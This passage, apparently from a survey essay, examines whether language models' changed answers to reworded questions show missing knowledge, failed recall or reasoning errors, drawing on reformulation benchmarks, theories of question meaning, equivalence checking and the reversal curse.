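The "if" in that last sentence is a weak point in the argument. When a model writes "October" and then "odd", a reader can see that it recalled the month and misjudged it. When it answers "odd" straight away, it may have recalled October and misjudged it, or it may not have recalled the month. The second error is a failure of recall, and therefore of knowledge. The experiment shows that the model had stored the fact, but other methods are needed to show which error it made.

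### When two facts do not combine

The same doubt arises when the answer depends on two stored facts, for example who Anya's employer is and where that employer has its offices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model on artificial facts of this kind, written as symbols instead of sentences. The model learned every fact but saw two-step questions about only some of them. It could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as the second step of some training question. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training continued.

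The researchers traced the failure to differences in what the model's layers, its successive processing stages, had learned to do. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieved the answer, and the upper layers only had to turn it into output. For a two-step question, the lower layers retrieved the employer correctly, but the upper layers then had to retrieve the employer's city, a fact they had never learned to retrieve.

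The researchers built a model that sends its input through the same layers twice, and it succeeded on all the types of two-step question. Writing down the intermediate answer probably helps in a similar way, because the employer's name then enters the lower layers again as text.

Zhang and colleagues say that the failure does not come from missing knowledge, and the model did store both facts. But it never retrieved the second fact while answering the two-step question, so the error is also a failure of recall. The experiment is therefore consistent with the view that facts are stored but not recalled. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar failure in another artificial setting. As training continued, the model became better at two-step questions and then worse. The decline arose in the second step, while the model still recalled both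 facts. If this means that the model could still state each fact when asked for it alone, this failure may also be one of recall.

Larger models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes tests in which Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through additional training. Without written steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew from ordinary training. How a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use that fact in a further step.

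When the prompt contains all the facts, a model doesn't need to recall them from its weights. Allen-Zhu (2026), a later instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, tested 64 models this way, all trained from scratch and ranging from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Most models scored within 5 percentage points of that, and the best, which were standard Transformers with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. A model would get this score if it solved a quarter of the problems and guessed on the rest.

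When a prompt stated the birth year directly, the same models found it at least 99% of the time. They could read a year from the prompt but could not follow one link to it, which is much better evidence of a reasoning-execution failure than an error about stored facts would be. However, these models had only learned to continue text, without the later training that teaches a model to answer questions and write out its reasoning, so the result cannot be applied to the assistants that people use.

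### Rewording the problem instead of the fact

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, also tested current models on equivalent forms of the same reasoning problems. They wrote 350 questions, each with four reformulations, and gave them to five models in April 2026. In one problem, the premises are that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and the question is whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version changes the first premise to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The answer is still yes, but the model has to take an extra step to reach it.

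The table gives results for three of the models, with extended reasoning off or on where the model allows it. For each kind of rewording, it shows how often the model got both the original question and the reworded one right.

| | GPT-5.4-mini, off | GPT-5.4-mini, on | GPT-5.4, off | GPT-5.4, on | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question alone | 98.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
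| Passive voice | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Double negation | 84.6% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Contrapositive | 72.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| All five versions right | 60.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini's results without extended reasoning are close to what the view predicts. Putting the sentence in the passive voice, which adds no logical step, caused almost no errors. Using the contrapositive caused many, but extended reasoning removed most of them. Prompting the model to think step by step raised the share of fully correct sets by only 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The model made no errors on the 50 questions reworded with De Morgan's laws, so not every logical rewording was difficult.

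Extra reasoning can also do harm. For GPT-5.4, it raised the share of fully correct sets from 50% to 94% on questions with several negations, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" questions, the model with extra reasoning answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and the benchmark counted all of these answers as wrong. The model also gave this answer to 24 of the 50 original questions, which suggests that it applied a stricter standard of proof in general and that sensitivity to wording was only part of the problem.

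In FormInv, Thomas and Thomas tested nine models on theorems from a library of computer-checked proofs. They reworded the theorems in up to eight ways, for example by changing the notation or replacing a term with its definition. On the first set of 50 theorems, DeepSeek V3 did best, getting 96.4% of individual answers right and 82% of theorems right in every wording. Independent errors at that rate, over about six wordings per theorem, would produce a gap of about this size.

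Random slips are still a poor explanation of the errors. The researchers ran each item eight times on several models, with sampling switched on. Of the theorems that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged correctly in the standard wording, 37.5% had at least one rewording that changed the answer, and 35.4% had a rewording that produced the wrong answer in at least six of the eight runs. If a reasoning step failed at random, the results should have varied much more between runs. To fit these results, s in the formula at the start of this section would have to depend on the wording.

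The number of steps doesn't fully explain which wordings cause errors either. Swapping the two sides of a comparison, as in "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", is about as small a step as mathematics has. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 16.7% of the items that did this, and on only 6–8% of those that replaced terms with definitions or alternative formulations. GPT-4o made no errors on the swapped comparisons and was wrong on 10% of the items that used definitions. The groups of items were small, though, and Thomas and Thomas warn against reading much into the exact order of the models.

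Most of the models had to answer within 20 tokens, so they could not write out a proof. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, could write one out, but they got only 80% and 78% of the theorems right in every wording, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. On a separate set of 100 harder theorems, they were the most consistent of the nine models. Thinking may help mainly when a problem has to be worked out. This would also fit the reworded mathematics problems of Faghih and colleagues, where a wrong answer can come from a mistake in the working.

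*InvariantBench* covers more kinds of problem, drawn from 16 tasks and varied in 12 ways. Smaller models lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the form changed. Wasi and colleagues found a rate of full consistency below 5% for most models, but this rate depends on difficulty as well as invariance. If full consistency means being right in all four forms, a model that scores below 5% must get at least 24% of its individual answers wrong. Some of these problems may have been too hard for the model in any form.

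Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a problem's difficulty from the effect of its form. If one version of a problem were simply harder, switching to it should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. When they compared two equally complex rewritings, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. They infer that models fail to recognise that the two versions are equivalent. This is evidence against the idea that extra steps cause all the inconsistency, although two versions can be equally hard overall and still lead to errors on different problems.

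### Right answers without the rule

A model can also keep giving the right answer without following the rules in the problem. In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2026) trained three small models from 2024 or earlier (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B) on chains of rules, such as "green things are cold" and "cold things are rough". Each problem stated a fact about someone called Anne and asked four true-or-false questions about what followed.

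All three models answered every unchanged test question correctly. Rewriting the rules using a single logical law, such as contraposition or double negation, left accuracy at 95% or higher. When the researchers combined two to five laws, BERT still scored 100% and TinyLlama 99%, but Qwen2 fell to 64.5%.

Despite these scores, BERT and TinyLlama may not be following the rules. When the researchers removed a rule that the conclusion needed, TinyLlama and Qwen2 scored exactly 25% and BERT 29.5%. Bao and Fu call this near chance, though random answers to true-or-false questions would score about 50%. A model would score 25% if removing the rule changed three of the four right answers and the model kept giving the old ones. The researchers suggest that the models completed a familiar chain without checking whether each link was there. The rewritten problems also included versions of the 80 examples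 used in training, which would make it easier to repeat the old answers.

### Whether there is a rule to misapply

Calling an error a failure of execution assumes that the model has a rule and applied it badly. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (November 2025) rejects this assumption. It describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a text x and gives a probability κ(y | x) to each possible continuation y. On this account, the model's "logic" is an approximate invariance of these probabilities, learned from regularities in the training data. The paper defines two measures of this invariance.

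The first, ε, concerns rewording. For every change t that preserves the logic of a text,

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

where V, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of continuations. The second, δ, concerns a rule of inference. For every text x and conclusion y that follows from it by the rule,

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

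If a model gives "yes, the ground is wet" a probability of 0.97 after the ordinary premise about rain and 0.72 after its contrapositive, then ε must be at least 0.25 and δ at least 0.28. Both conditions must hold in every case, so a single awkward wording can determine both values, much as a single wrong answer decides the strict score.

If this account is complete, saying that the model knows the rule but slipped means only that δ would be small for most texts and is large for this one. The rule is a standard from logic that the person testing the model supplies, and the model contains no separate rule that it failed to follow. One could still sort errors by the kind of problem on which they occur, but not by whether the model lacked a rule or failed to apply it.

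One weakness of the account is that almost any system with uncertain output fits it. A program that applies contraposition by an explicit rule but crashes one time in twenty also turns inputs into probabilities of outputs, and it clearly has a rule that it sometimes fails to carry out. Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether it is like this program. Zhang and colleagues did so in their small model and found one stage that produced the intermediate answer and another that failed to use it. At least in that model, it makes sense to say that a process broke down partway. The paper on Markov kernels contains definitions and a plan for experiments, but no measurements.

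A second reply accepts that a model can have rules but denies that it has a rule it uses erratically. Someone who can contrapose a sentence about rain but not one about triangles may have learned some examples rather than contraposition itself. This applies the strict view of factual knowledge to rules. Liu, Dong and colleagues provide some support for this reply. When they stated the rules of logical equivalence in the prompt, with explanations and formulas, accuracy on rewritten problems hardly changed, going from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen3-Next-80B. So these models were not just missing information about logic. But a model still has to apply a rule it is given in the prompt, so the same result would follow if the models already knew the rules and applied them badly.

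The kind of mistake a model makes may also indicate whether it has a rule. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 problems on which a theory of human reasoning predicts a specific mistake. For example, people learn that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. They then learn that Sally has a king. About 60% conclude that Mary has an ace, which does not follow. According to the theory, people drop the alternative about John too early and can recover by asking themselves further questions.

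Models that users rated higher had a larger share of errors of the predicted kind, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Reversing the order of the premises made many models less likely to commit the fallacy, as it does with people. These errors suggest a method of reasoning with a particular weakness rather than no method. But the researchers chose the problems because they invite such fallacies, so the result may not extend to contraposition or to theorems.

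The best evidence against the second reply comes from running the same model with and without extended reasoning. When Gu and Chen turned it on, GPT-5.4-mini's score on contrapositives rose from 72.4% to 94.5%. If this setting leaves the weights unchanged, the weights already contained whatever the model needed to solve most of these problems. But the model might not have used contraposition as a rule. Given that the ground is dry, it could instead have supposed that it is raining, inferred that the ground is wet, and reached a contradiction. Someone who says that knowing a rule means being able to apply it at once can therefore still deny that the model knows contraposition.

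Even then, the second reply concerns only rules. Suppose a model answers "October" whenever someone asks for Anya's birth month, then wrongly says that October is an odd month. It may not know which months are even, but it has still recalled when she was born.

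## Whether the two questions are really equivalent

"Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "At which club did Oasis make their live debut?" look like paraphrases, but "Manchester" correctly answers only the first. A model that answers "Manchester" to the first and "the Boardwalk" to the second has made no mistake. A changed answer is evidence of missing knowledge, failed recall, separate stores or bad reasoning only if the two questions are equivalent, and there are several standards for deciding whether they are.

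### What a question means

By the simplest standard, two statements are equivalent if they have the same truth conditions, meaning they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Questions are neither true nor false, so theorists have looked at their answers instead. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* describes two traditional families of theory that do this.

The first goes back to Charles Hamblin, who wrote in 1973 that a question sets up a choice between the propositions that count as answers to it. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* explains, the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers, true and false. For the two questions about Oasis, the sets begin like this:

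- Where did Oasis play their first gig? {Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, Oasis first played at the Haçienda, …}
- Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? {Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, Blur first played at the Boardwalk, …}

The sets share one member, the true answer to both questions. The two questions therefore depend on the same fact, but they offer different choices.

Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed the second theory in 1984. It is based on the full answer to a question, which leaves nothing out. If Paul and Nina are coming to dinner and nobody else is, the full answer to "Who is coming?" is that only Paul and Nina are. A question sorts all the ways the world might be into groups, with one full answer for each group. The table shows these groups for an imaginary world with two bands and two clubs.

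| Oasis first played at | Blur first played at | Where did Oasis first play? | Which bands first played at the Boardwalk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Boardwalk | The Boardwalk | The Boardwalk | Both |
| The Boardwalk | The Haçienda | The Boardwalk | Only Oasis |
| The Haçienda | The Boardwalk | The Haçienda | Only Blur |
| The Haçienda | The Haçienda | The Haçienda | Neither |

The question about Oasis sorts the four possibilities into two groups, and the question about the Boardwalk sorts them into four. On this theory, one question entails another if every full answer to the first also settles the second. The question about the Boardwalk entails the one about Oasis only because there are just two clubs. With a third club, the answer "only Blur" would no longer settle where Oasis played, and neither question would entail the other.

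The argument that conflicting answers cannot both express knowledge applies only if the answers conflict. Suppose a model answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where one band first played, but names a different band, Blur, when asked the reverse question. The second answer may be false, but it doesn't contradict the first, since two bands can start at the same club. The answers conflict only if the reverse question presupposes that exactly one band did. Models often fail on reverse questions, but these failures need not be inconsistencies. Reverse questions also need careful wording, because "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" could mean "Which band was the first to play there?", which is about a different fact.

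### Where the standards diverge

Testers can choose from at least four standards of equivalence. Two queries may count as equivalent if their full correct answers have the same truth conditions, if each query entails the other, if they have the same possible answers, or if the person asking wants the same information from both. The table applies these standards to three pairs of queries.

| Pair of questions | Same truth conditions | Mutual entailment | Same possible answers | Same information sought |
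|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who on the guest list is coming? / Who on the guest list is not coming? | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Where was Mark Twain born? / Where was Samuel Clemens born? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the asker knows they are one man |
| Where did Oasis first play? / Which band first played at the Boardwalk? | Yes, if Oasis was the only such band | No | No | No |

The guest list pair passes the test of mutual entailment, because anyone who knows exactly who is coming also knows who is not. But "Paul" can't be the right answer to both questions. A program that checked only whether the two answers matched would count a model as inconsistent for getting both right.

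Even questions with the same possible answers can need different replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?" They have the same two full answers, but "yes" is an acceptable reply only to the first.

Sameness of truth conditions is a particularly weak standard for equivalence in mathematics. Every theorem is true in all circumstances, so "2 + 2 = 4" has the same truth conditions as Pythagoras's theorem, though neither is a rewording of the other. Tests that reword theorems, such as FormInv, therefore need a stricter standard, such as requiring that a reader can turn one version into the other by replacing terms with their definitions.

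### Two names for one thing

In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege asked why "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial, while "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery in astronomy. Both names stand for the planet Venus. Someone unaware of the discovery can accept that the morning star appears before sunrise and doubt that the evening star ever does. This person is missing a fact but is not irrational, and logic alone would not correct the mistake. Frege concluded that a name has a sense, the way it presents a thing, as well as a reference, the thing itself.

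A model may have learned where Mark Twain was born only from text that calls him by that name. To give Samuel Clemens's birthplace, it also needs the fact that Clemens was Twain's real name. If it answers incorrectly, it may lack or fail to recall that fact rather than the birthplace. A tester can check by asking separately who Samuel Clemens was.

Frege's puzzle is a problem for the strict view whichever way one solves it. On Frege's account, the sentences about Twain and Clemens express different thoughts, so the questions are not fully equivalent. Other philosophers hold that a name contributes only the thing it stands for, so the two sentences express the same proposition. But then a rational person can know a proposition under one wording and doubt it under another, so knowing it does not guarantee consistent answers.

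The puzzle is an excuse only for failures that come from not knowing that two expressions mean or name the same thing. It is a weak excuse when a model can explain that a band's "live debut" is its first gig but still answers the two questions differently.

### What the wording reveals about the asker

A question's wording also conveys more than its literal content. A question presupposes a statement if it has a correct answer only when that statement is true. "Why did Oasis play their first gig at the Haçienda?" presupposes that they did. They didn't, so the right response is to correct the mistake, whereas "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Haçienda?" can be answered with just "no".

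Emphasis can change a question's meaning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question is incomplete until the asker specifies a contrast. One can ask why *birds* fly south for the winter, when mammals and reptiles do not, or why birds fly *south* for the winter rather than north or west. These questions use the same words but have different right answers.

Vocabulary suggests how much the asker knows. Someone who asks about a "myocardial infarction" is more likely to have medical training than someone who asks about a "heart attack". An assistant can reasonably give the second person a plainer explanation, but it should tell both people the same causes.

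For a system that only predicts text, even the facts it states may properly depend on the wording. Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation, and s the kind of writer or source. Then

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | s, x)

Suppose music journalists name the right club, the Boardwalk, 95% of the time and casual fans 60% of the time. Suppose also that journalists wrote 80% of the pages that use one wording of the question and 20% of the pages that use another, and that fans wrote the rest. A perfect predictor then gives "the Boardwalk" a probability of 88% after the first wording and 67% after the second. It has the same information in both cases, and it would make worse predictions if it ignored the wording.

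*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) includes an example that looks like this kind of prediction. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, a passage about an earthquake and asked for the earthquake's initial suspected cause. The model answered correctly. When they added the letter "A" after the question mark, it listed options from A to D and chose a wrong one. The researchers treat the added letter as leaving the meaning unchanged, but in ordinary text an "A" after a question often begins a list of choices. It is therefore sensible for a predictor to continue the list, though not to choose a wrong option.

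Developers train assistants to answer users' questions, and a user who asks where Oasis first played wants to know where they played, not what a typical page would say next. The wording of the question can therefore reasonably affect how much detail an assistant gives, its tone and any corrections it makes, but not which club it names. If a model has only learned to continue text, a change of answer is weaker evidence that it lacks the fact.

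### When formal logic and people disagree

Tests that use logical transformations assume that if a rule of logic makes two problems equivalent, a good reasoner will treat them alike. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, examined cases where people do not. Take these two arguments:

- Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany. She is not in Germany. Therefore, she is in Stockholm.
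- Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden. She is not in Sweden. Therefore, she is in Stockholm.

Both arguments have the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", which is valid in formal logic. People accept the first conclusion but usually reject the second, because they know that Stockholm is in Sweden. Chan and colleagues call the second argument a rulebreaker. They also used a conditional version with the premises "If Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm" and "Anne is in Stockholm". In formal logic, it follows that Anne is not in Sweden.

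The researchers generated 12,800 rulebreakers and paired each with an ordinary argument that differed only in the name of a country or a category. They put every argument to the models in ten phrasings. A model got a pair right if it accepted the ordinary conclusion and rejected the rulebreaker's, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Of the seven models, all released in 2024, Llama 3 8B did best, with 60.9% of pairs right. Gemma 2 27B got only 7.1%. GPT-4o, tested in January 2025, scored below the small Phi-3-mini's 20.8%. Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o accepted all the ordinary conclusions, so nearly all their errors came from accepting the rulebreakers as well.

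A lack of geographical knowledge does not explain these errors, because the researchers first asked each model to complete sentences such as "Stockholm is in" and left out the 20 cities that any model got wrong. The six models whose probabilities were available were also less confident when they wrongly accepted a rulebreaker than when they rightly accepted an ordinary conclusion. Llama 3 8B's average confidence was 77% in the first case and 90% in the second. This suggests that facts such as Stockholm's location had some influence on the models' answers, but often too little to change them.

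Whether the models were wrong depends on the standard used to judge them. Given that Stockholm is in Sweden, the premises of a rulebreaker contradict each other, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. One phrasing of the question asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, and a logician could answer yes. Chan and colleagues instead use typical human reasoning as the standard. They rely on earlier experiments with dozens of similar arguments and do not report how people do on the 25,600 arguments in their own study.

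Two tests can therefore grade the same behaviour in opposite ways. A test of formal reasoning would treat the switch from Germany to Sweden as irrelevant and mark a model correct for saying yes both times, while RULEBREAKERS marks it wrong. Chan and colleagues also cite findings that the everyday meaning of "if" and "or" varies with the content of the sentences they connect. Rewriting "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", as Liu, Dong and colleagues do, is valid in formal logic, but people may not always take the two to mean the same thing.

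### How testers check their pairs

Testers usually check whether two questions are equivalent by asking people, using an entailment model (a program trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another), or asking a general language model to judge. Some combine these methods, as Faghih and colleagues did for their paraphrases.

Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions for their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They tell it to imagine being an expert in the field and to accept a new query only if:

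- each query entails the other;
- the new query adds no irrelevant information and leaves out nothing important;
- it keeps the original meaning in the context of the field, including equivalent technical terms;
- it would have the same correct answer.

Under the instructions, the judge should reject a query that assumes extra knowledge or asks for a different detail, such as ratios instead of percentage shares. These instructions combine several standards and would exclude all reverse questions, because those have different correct answers from the originals.

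Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, judged reworded logic problems by a partly different list of criteria. Human annotators and two language models scored each problem from 1 to 5 on whether it kept its meaning and answer, whether it was clear, and whether it still needed exactly the same reasoning. Average scores for the five sets of problems ranged from 4.2 to 4.9, where a 4 means minor flaws. The reasoning criterion would rule out many contrapositives, since they can add a step. A tester who adopts it therefore removes from the test many of the cases in which a model knows the facts but reasons badly.

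Li and colleagues also measured how close the reworded problems were to the originals using embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This is a weak check by itself. Sharma and colleagues used an automatic search to replace words in a question until the model gave a bad answer, allowing only versions whose similarity to the original was above a set limit. With the limit at 0.90, the search succeeded on every question with Gemma 3 1B, but their judge rejected all the new questions as not equivalent. With the limit at 0.99, the success rate fell from 80% to 20% after the judge's check. The drop is large, although the rates imply only about 15 questions at each setting.

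Model judges make mistakes too. Two people reviewed 150 examples, and of the pairs that the judge had accepted, one agreed with 81.5% and the other with 89.3%. The two reviewers agreed with each other about as much as each agreed with the judge, so some pairs may have no clear verdict. Their agreement with each other was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

Several of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues present as successful are open to doubt. In one, the rewording changed "the initial suspected cause" of an earthquake to "the leading theory" of what triggered it. According to the passage, experts first suspected one fault and later blamed another, so the two questions could have different answers. In another, the original question was who an investment company's competitors were, and the new version was "which companies" competed with it. The passage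 lists only types of competitor, such as investment banks, so the model's reply that it could not answer is defensible.

### How bad pairs inflate inconsistency

Let e be the share of pairs that are not equivalent, u the rate at which answers differ on those pairs, and v the rate at which they differ on the equivalent ones. The observed rate of disagreement is then

D = e · u + (1 − e) · v

Suppose that 5% of the pairs are not equivalent and that the model's answers differ on all of them. If a tester observes disagreement on 12% of all pairs, the non-equivalent pairs account for 5 percentage points and the model's inconsistency accounts for the other 7. Its rate of inconsistency on the equivalent pairs is then 0.07/0.95, or about 7.4%.

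The correction is smaller if some of the non-equivalent pairs happen to have the same answer. If answers differ on only half of them, 9.5 of the 12 points are due to the model. The correction is larger if the check accepts more non-equivalent pairs. The more favourable of the two reviewers of Sharma and colleagues' judge found that 10.7% of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent. At that rate, if answers differ on all the non-equivalent pairs, only 1.3 of the 12 points remain.

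Searching for rewordings that make a model fail produces more pairs that aren't equivalent, because the easiest way to change an answer is often to change the question. These pairs will then be more common among the failures than in the test as a whole. A check for equivalence can also be too strict. Sharma and colleagues' judge rejected 12% to 19% of the pairs that the reviewers considered equivalent. If these tend to be the most unusual rewordings, leaving them out makes a model look more consistent than it is.

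### Separating a difference in wording from chance

Even with a perfectly equivalent pair, sampling can make the answers differ. The standard remedy is to ask each version many times and test whether the rates of each answer are the same. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, published that September, point out a difficulty with this remedy. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, allowing only "yes" or "no". It said yes 87.0% of the time when the question called him "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time with "R.A. Fisher". (The paper gives two versions of the second question, one of which also changes "great" to "a great man", so the full stops may not be the only cause.)

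With eight answers to each version, chance would typically move the gap between the two rates by about 14 percentage points, so a true difference of 8 points would be undetectable. The researchers drew 168,700 answers to each version, which reduces the chance variation to about 0.1 points and makes the difference unmistakable. But with enough answers, a standard test will detect almost any difference, even a tiny one caused by a trivial change of wording.

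Acharyya and colleagues therefore changed what the test compares. The tester first lists rewordings that should not matter. For Fisher, these included adding "Professor", writing out his first name, and replacing "was a" with "worked as a". The test then works in four steps:

1. Pick m of these rewordings at random and ask each one r times.
2. Work out the share of "yes" answers for each, p̂₁, …, p̂ₘ.
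3. Ask the new query r times and work out its share, p̂′.
4. Find the smallest gap, T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|, and report a real difference only if T exceeds a threshold ε.

If at least one irrelevant rewording produces nearly the same share as the new query, T is small and the test detects no difference. The researchers choose m, r and ε to limit false alarms while detecting as many real differences as their budget allows. In one run with a budget of 5 million answers, they estimated that irrelevant rewordings produced "yes" between 89.8% and 100% of the time, and they set ε to 0.085.

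The new test seldom reported a difference between writing Fisher's initials as "RA" and as "R.A.". It did report one when Fisher was described as a eugenicist instead of a statistician and, given enough answers, when he was described as a geneticist. Its guarantee against false alarms required at least 2 million answers for one question. The experiment covered only one small model, at a setting that makes unlikely answers more common, and the question asked for an opinion, so it had no correct answer.

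The test also leaves the tester to decide which questions are equivalent. Acharyya and colleagues put "biostatistician" on the list of irrelevant changes but not "geneticist", although Fisher worked in both statistics and genetics. The test also takes for granted that irrelevant rewording changes the answers, by up to 10 points in this example. A defender of the strict view would say that this variation is itself the failure of invariance, so a new query whose answer falls within that range does not show that the model is consistent.

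## Facts that a model can state in one direction only

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although both answers depend on the same fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called this kind of failure the reversal curse. Researchers disagree about whether such a model never learned the link from mother to son, learned it but cannot recall it, or stores the two directions as separate items.

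Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on facts about invented people, whom the models could not have read about before. For 30 of these people, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. The models saw each fact in 30 wordings and then answered new questions in both directions. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

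| Order in training | Direct question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, a stricter test for descriptions than for names. The researchers also tested for a weak reverse link. After name-first training, they gave each model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. None of the 12 training runs showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the right name was slightly less probable.

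Researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people by asking it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for a child of each of these parents, GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for 33% of the pairs. This 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%, because GPT-4 had already named the parent in every pair. Selecting the pairs this way somewhat overstates the gap between the two directions.

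GPT-4's safety training might also have made it decline to discuss private individuals. However, Llama 1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues treat this experiment as tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which these names appeared in GPT-4's training data.

### Why training strengthens one direction

Suppose a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington. Write A for her name, B for the film's title, and r for the words between them. Training raises the probability of the whole sentence, whose logarithm is a sum of three terms:

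log p(A, r, B) = log p(A) + log p(r | A) + log p(B | A, r)

The last term strengthens the path from A to B in four steps:

1. The model reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of" and gives the title a low probability.
2. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would raise that probability, and makes the changes.
3. After many repetitions, the model's internal state on reading the name carries information about the film, so the model can continue with the title.
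4. By the time the model reaches the title, the name has already gone by, so it never has to predict the name from the title.

A reverse question depends on p(A | B, r′), which does not appear in the sum. Here r′ stands for words such as "Who directed". Training raises p(A), which makes the name more likely at the start of a text, but it does the same for every other name in the training set, and this increase does not connect the name with the title.

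Bayes' theorem ties p(A | B) to p(B | A), so someone who learns one should adjust the other. But a language model's probabilities are about texts, and a text with the name first differs from one with the title first, so the model could predict each correctly without connecting them. People often state the same fact in both orders, though, so training on "A is B" should lead a good predictor to assign "B is A" a higher probability. Berglund and colleagues point out that this did not happen in their models.

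There is some evidence that ordinary training works the same way. In a 2023 study, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts influenced the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Texts with the two items in the same order as the query had far more influence than texts with them in the opposite order.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Models can usually reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave four GPT-3 models three worked examples and then a statement about an invented person, and asked them to state it in reverse. Three of the models scored 100% in both directions. The smallest scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

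When the statement is in the prompt, the model has both the name and the title and only has to copy one of them. After training, it is given only the title and must retrieve the name from its weights. The reversal curse is therefore a failure of knowledge, not of reasoning execution. The model can infer "B is A" from "A is B", and could presumably do so here if the title led it to write out the original sentence. This comparison does not show whether the failure is in encoding or recall.

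### Evidence that the link is missing

If training never strengthens the path from B to A, adding text in the opposite order should strengthen it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text together with a backwards copy of it. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" becomes "Tom Cruise of mother the is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The model still processes text from left to right, but it has to predict the mother's name after the son's. In another version, the researchers cut the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the chunks.

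They gave Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, further training on the same kind of invented people:

| Training text | Name first: direct | Name first: reverse | Description first: direct | Description first: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 80.3% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| With backwards copy, names kept intact | 79.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 6.0% |
| With backwards copy, random chunks | 78.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

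Keeping only names intact barely helped with reverse questions that ask for a description, probably because the backwards copy scrambles the description's words. The gains were much smaller for questions about real people. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on ordinary text, named the celebrity child of a given parent at least once in ten tries for 3.9% of questions. Training on both ordinary and backwards text, with the same amount of computing, raised this to 10.4%.

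The links that a model learns from backwards text can be very narrow. Golovneva and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. When the backwards text kept names intact, a model could give a person's full name from six details 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3%. It seems the model had to write the first name before it could produce the last.

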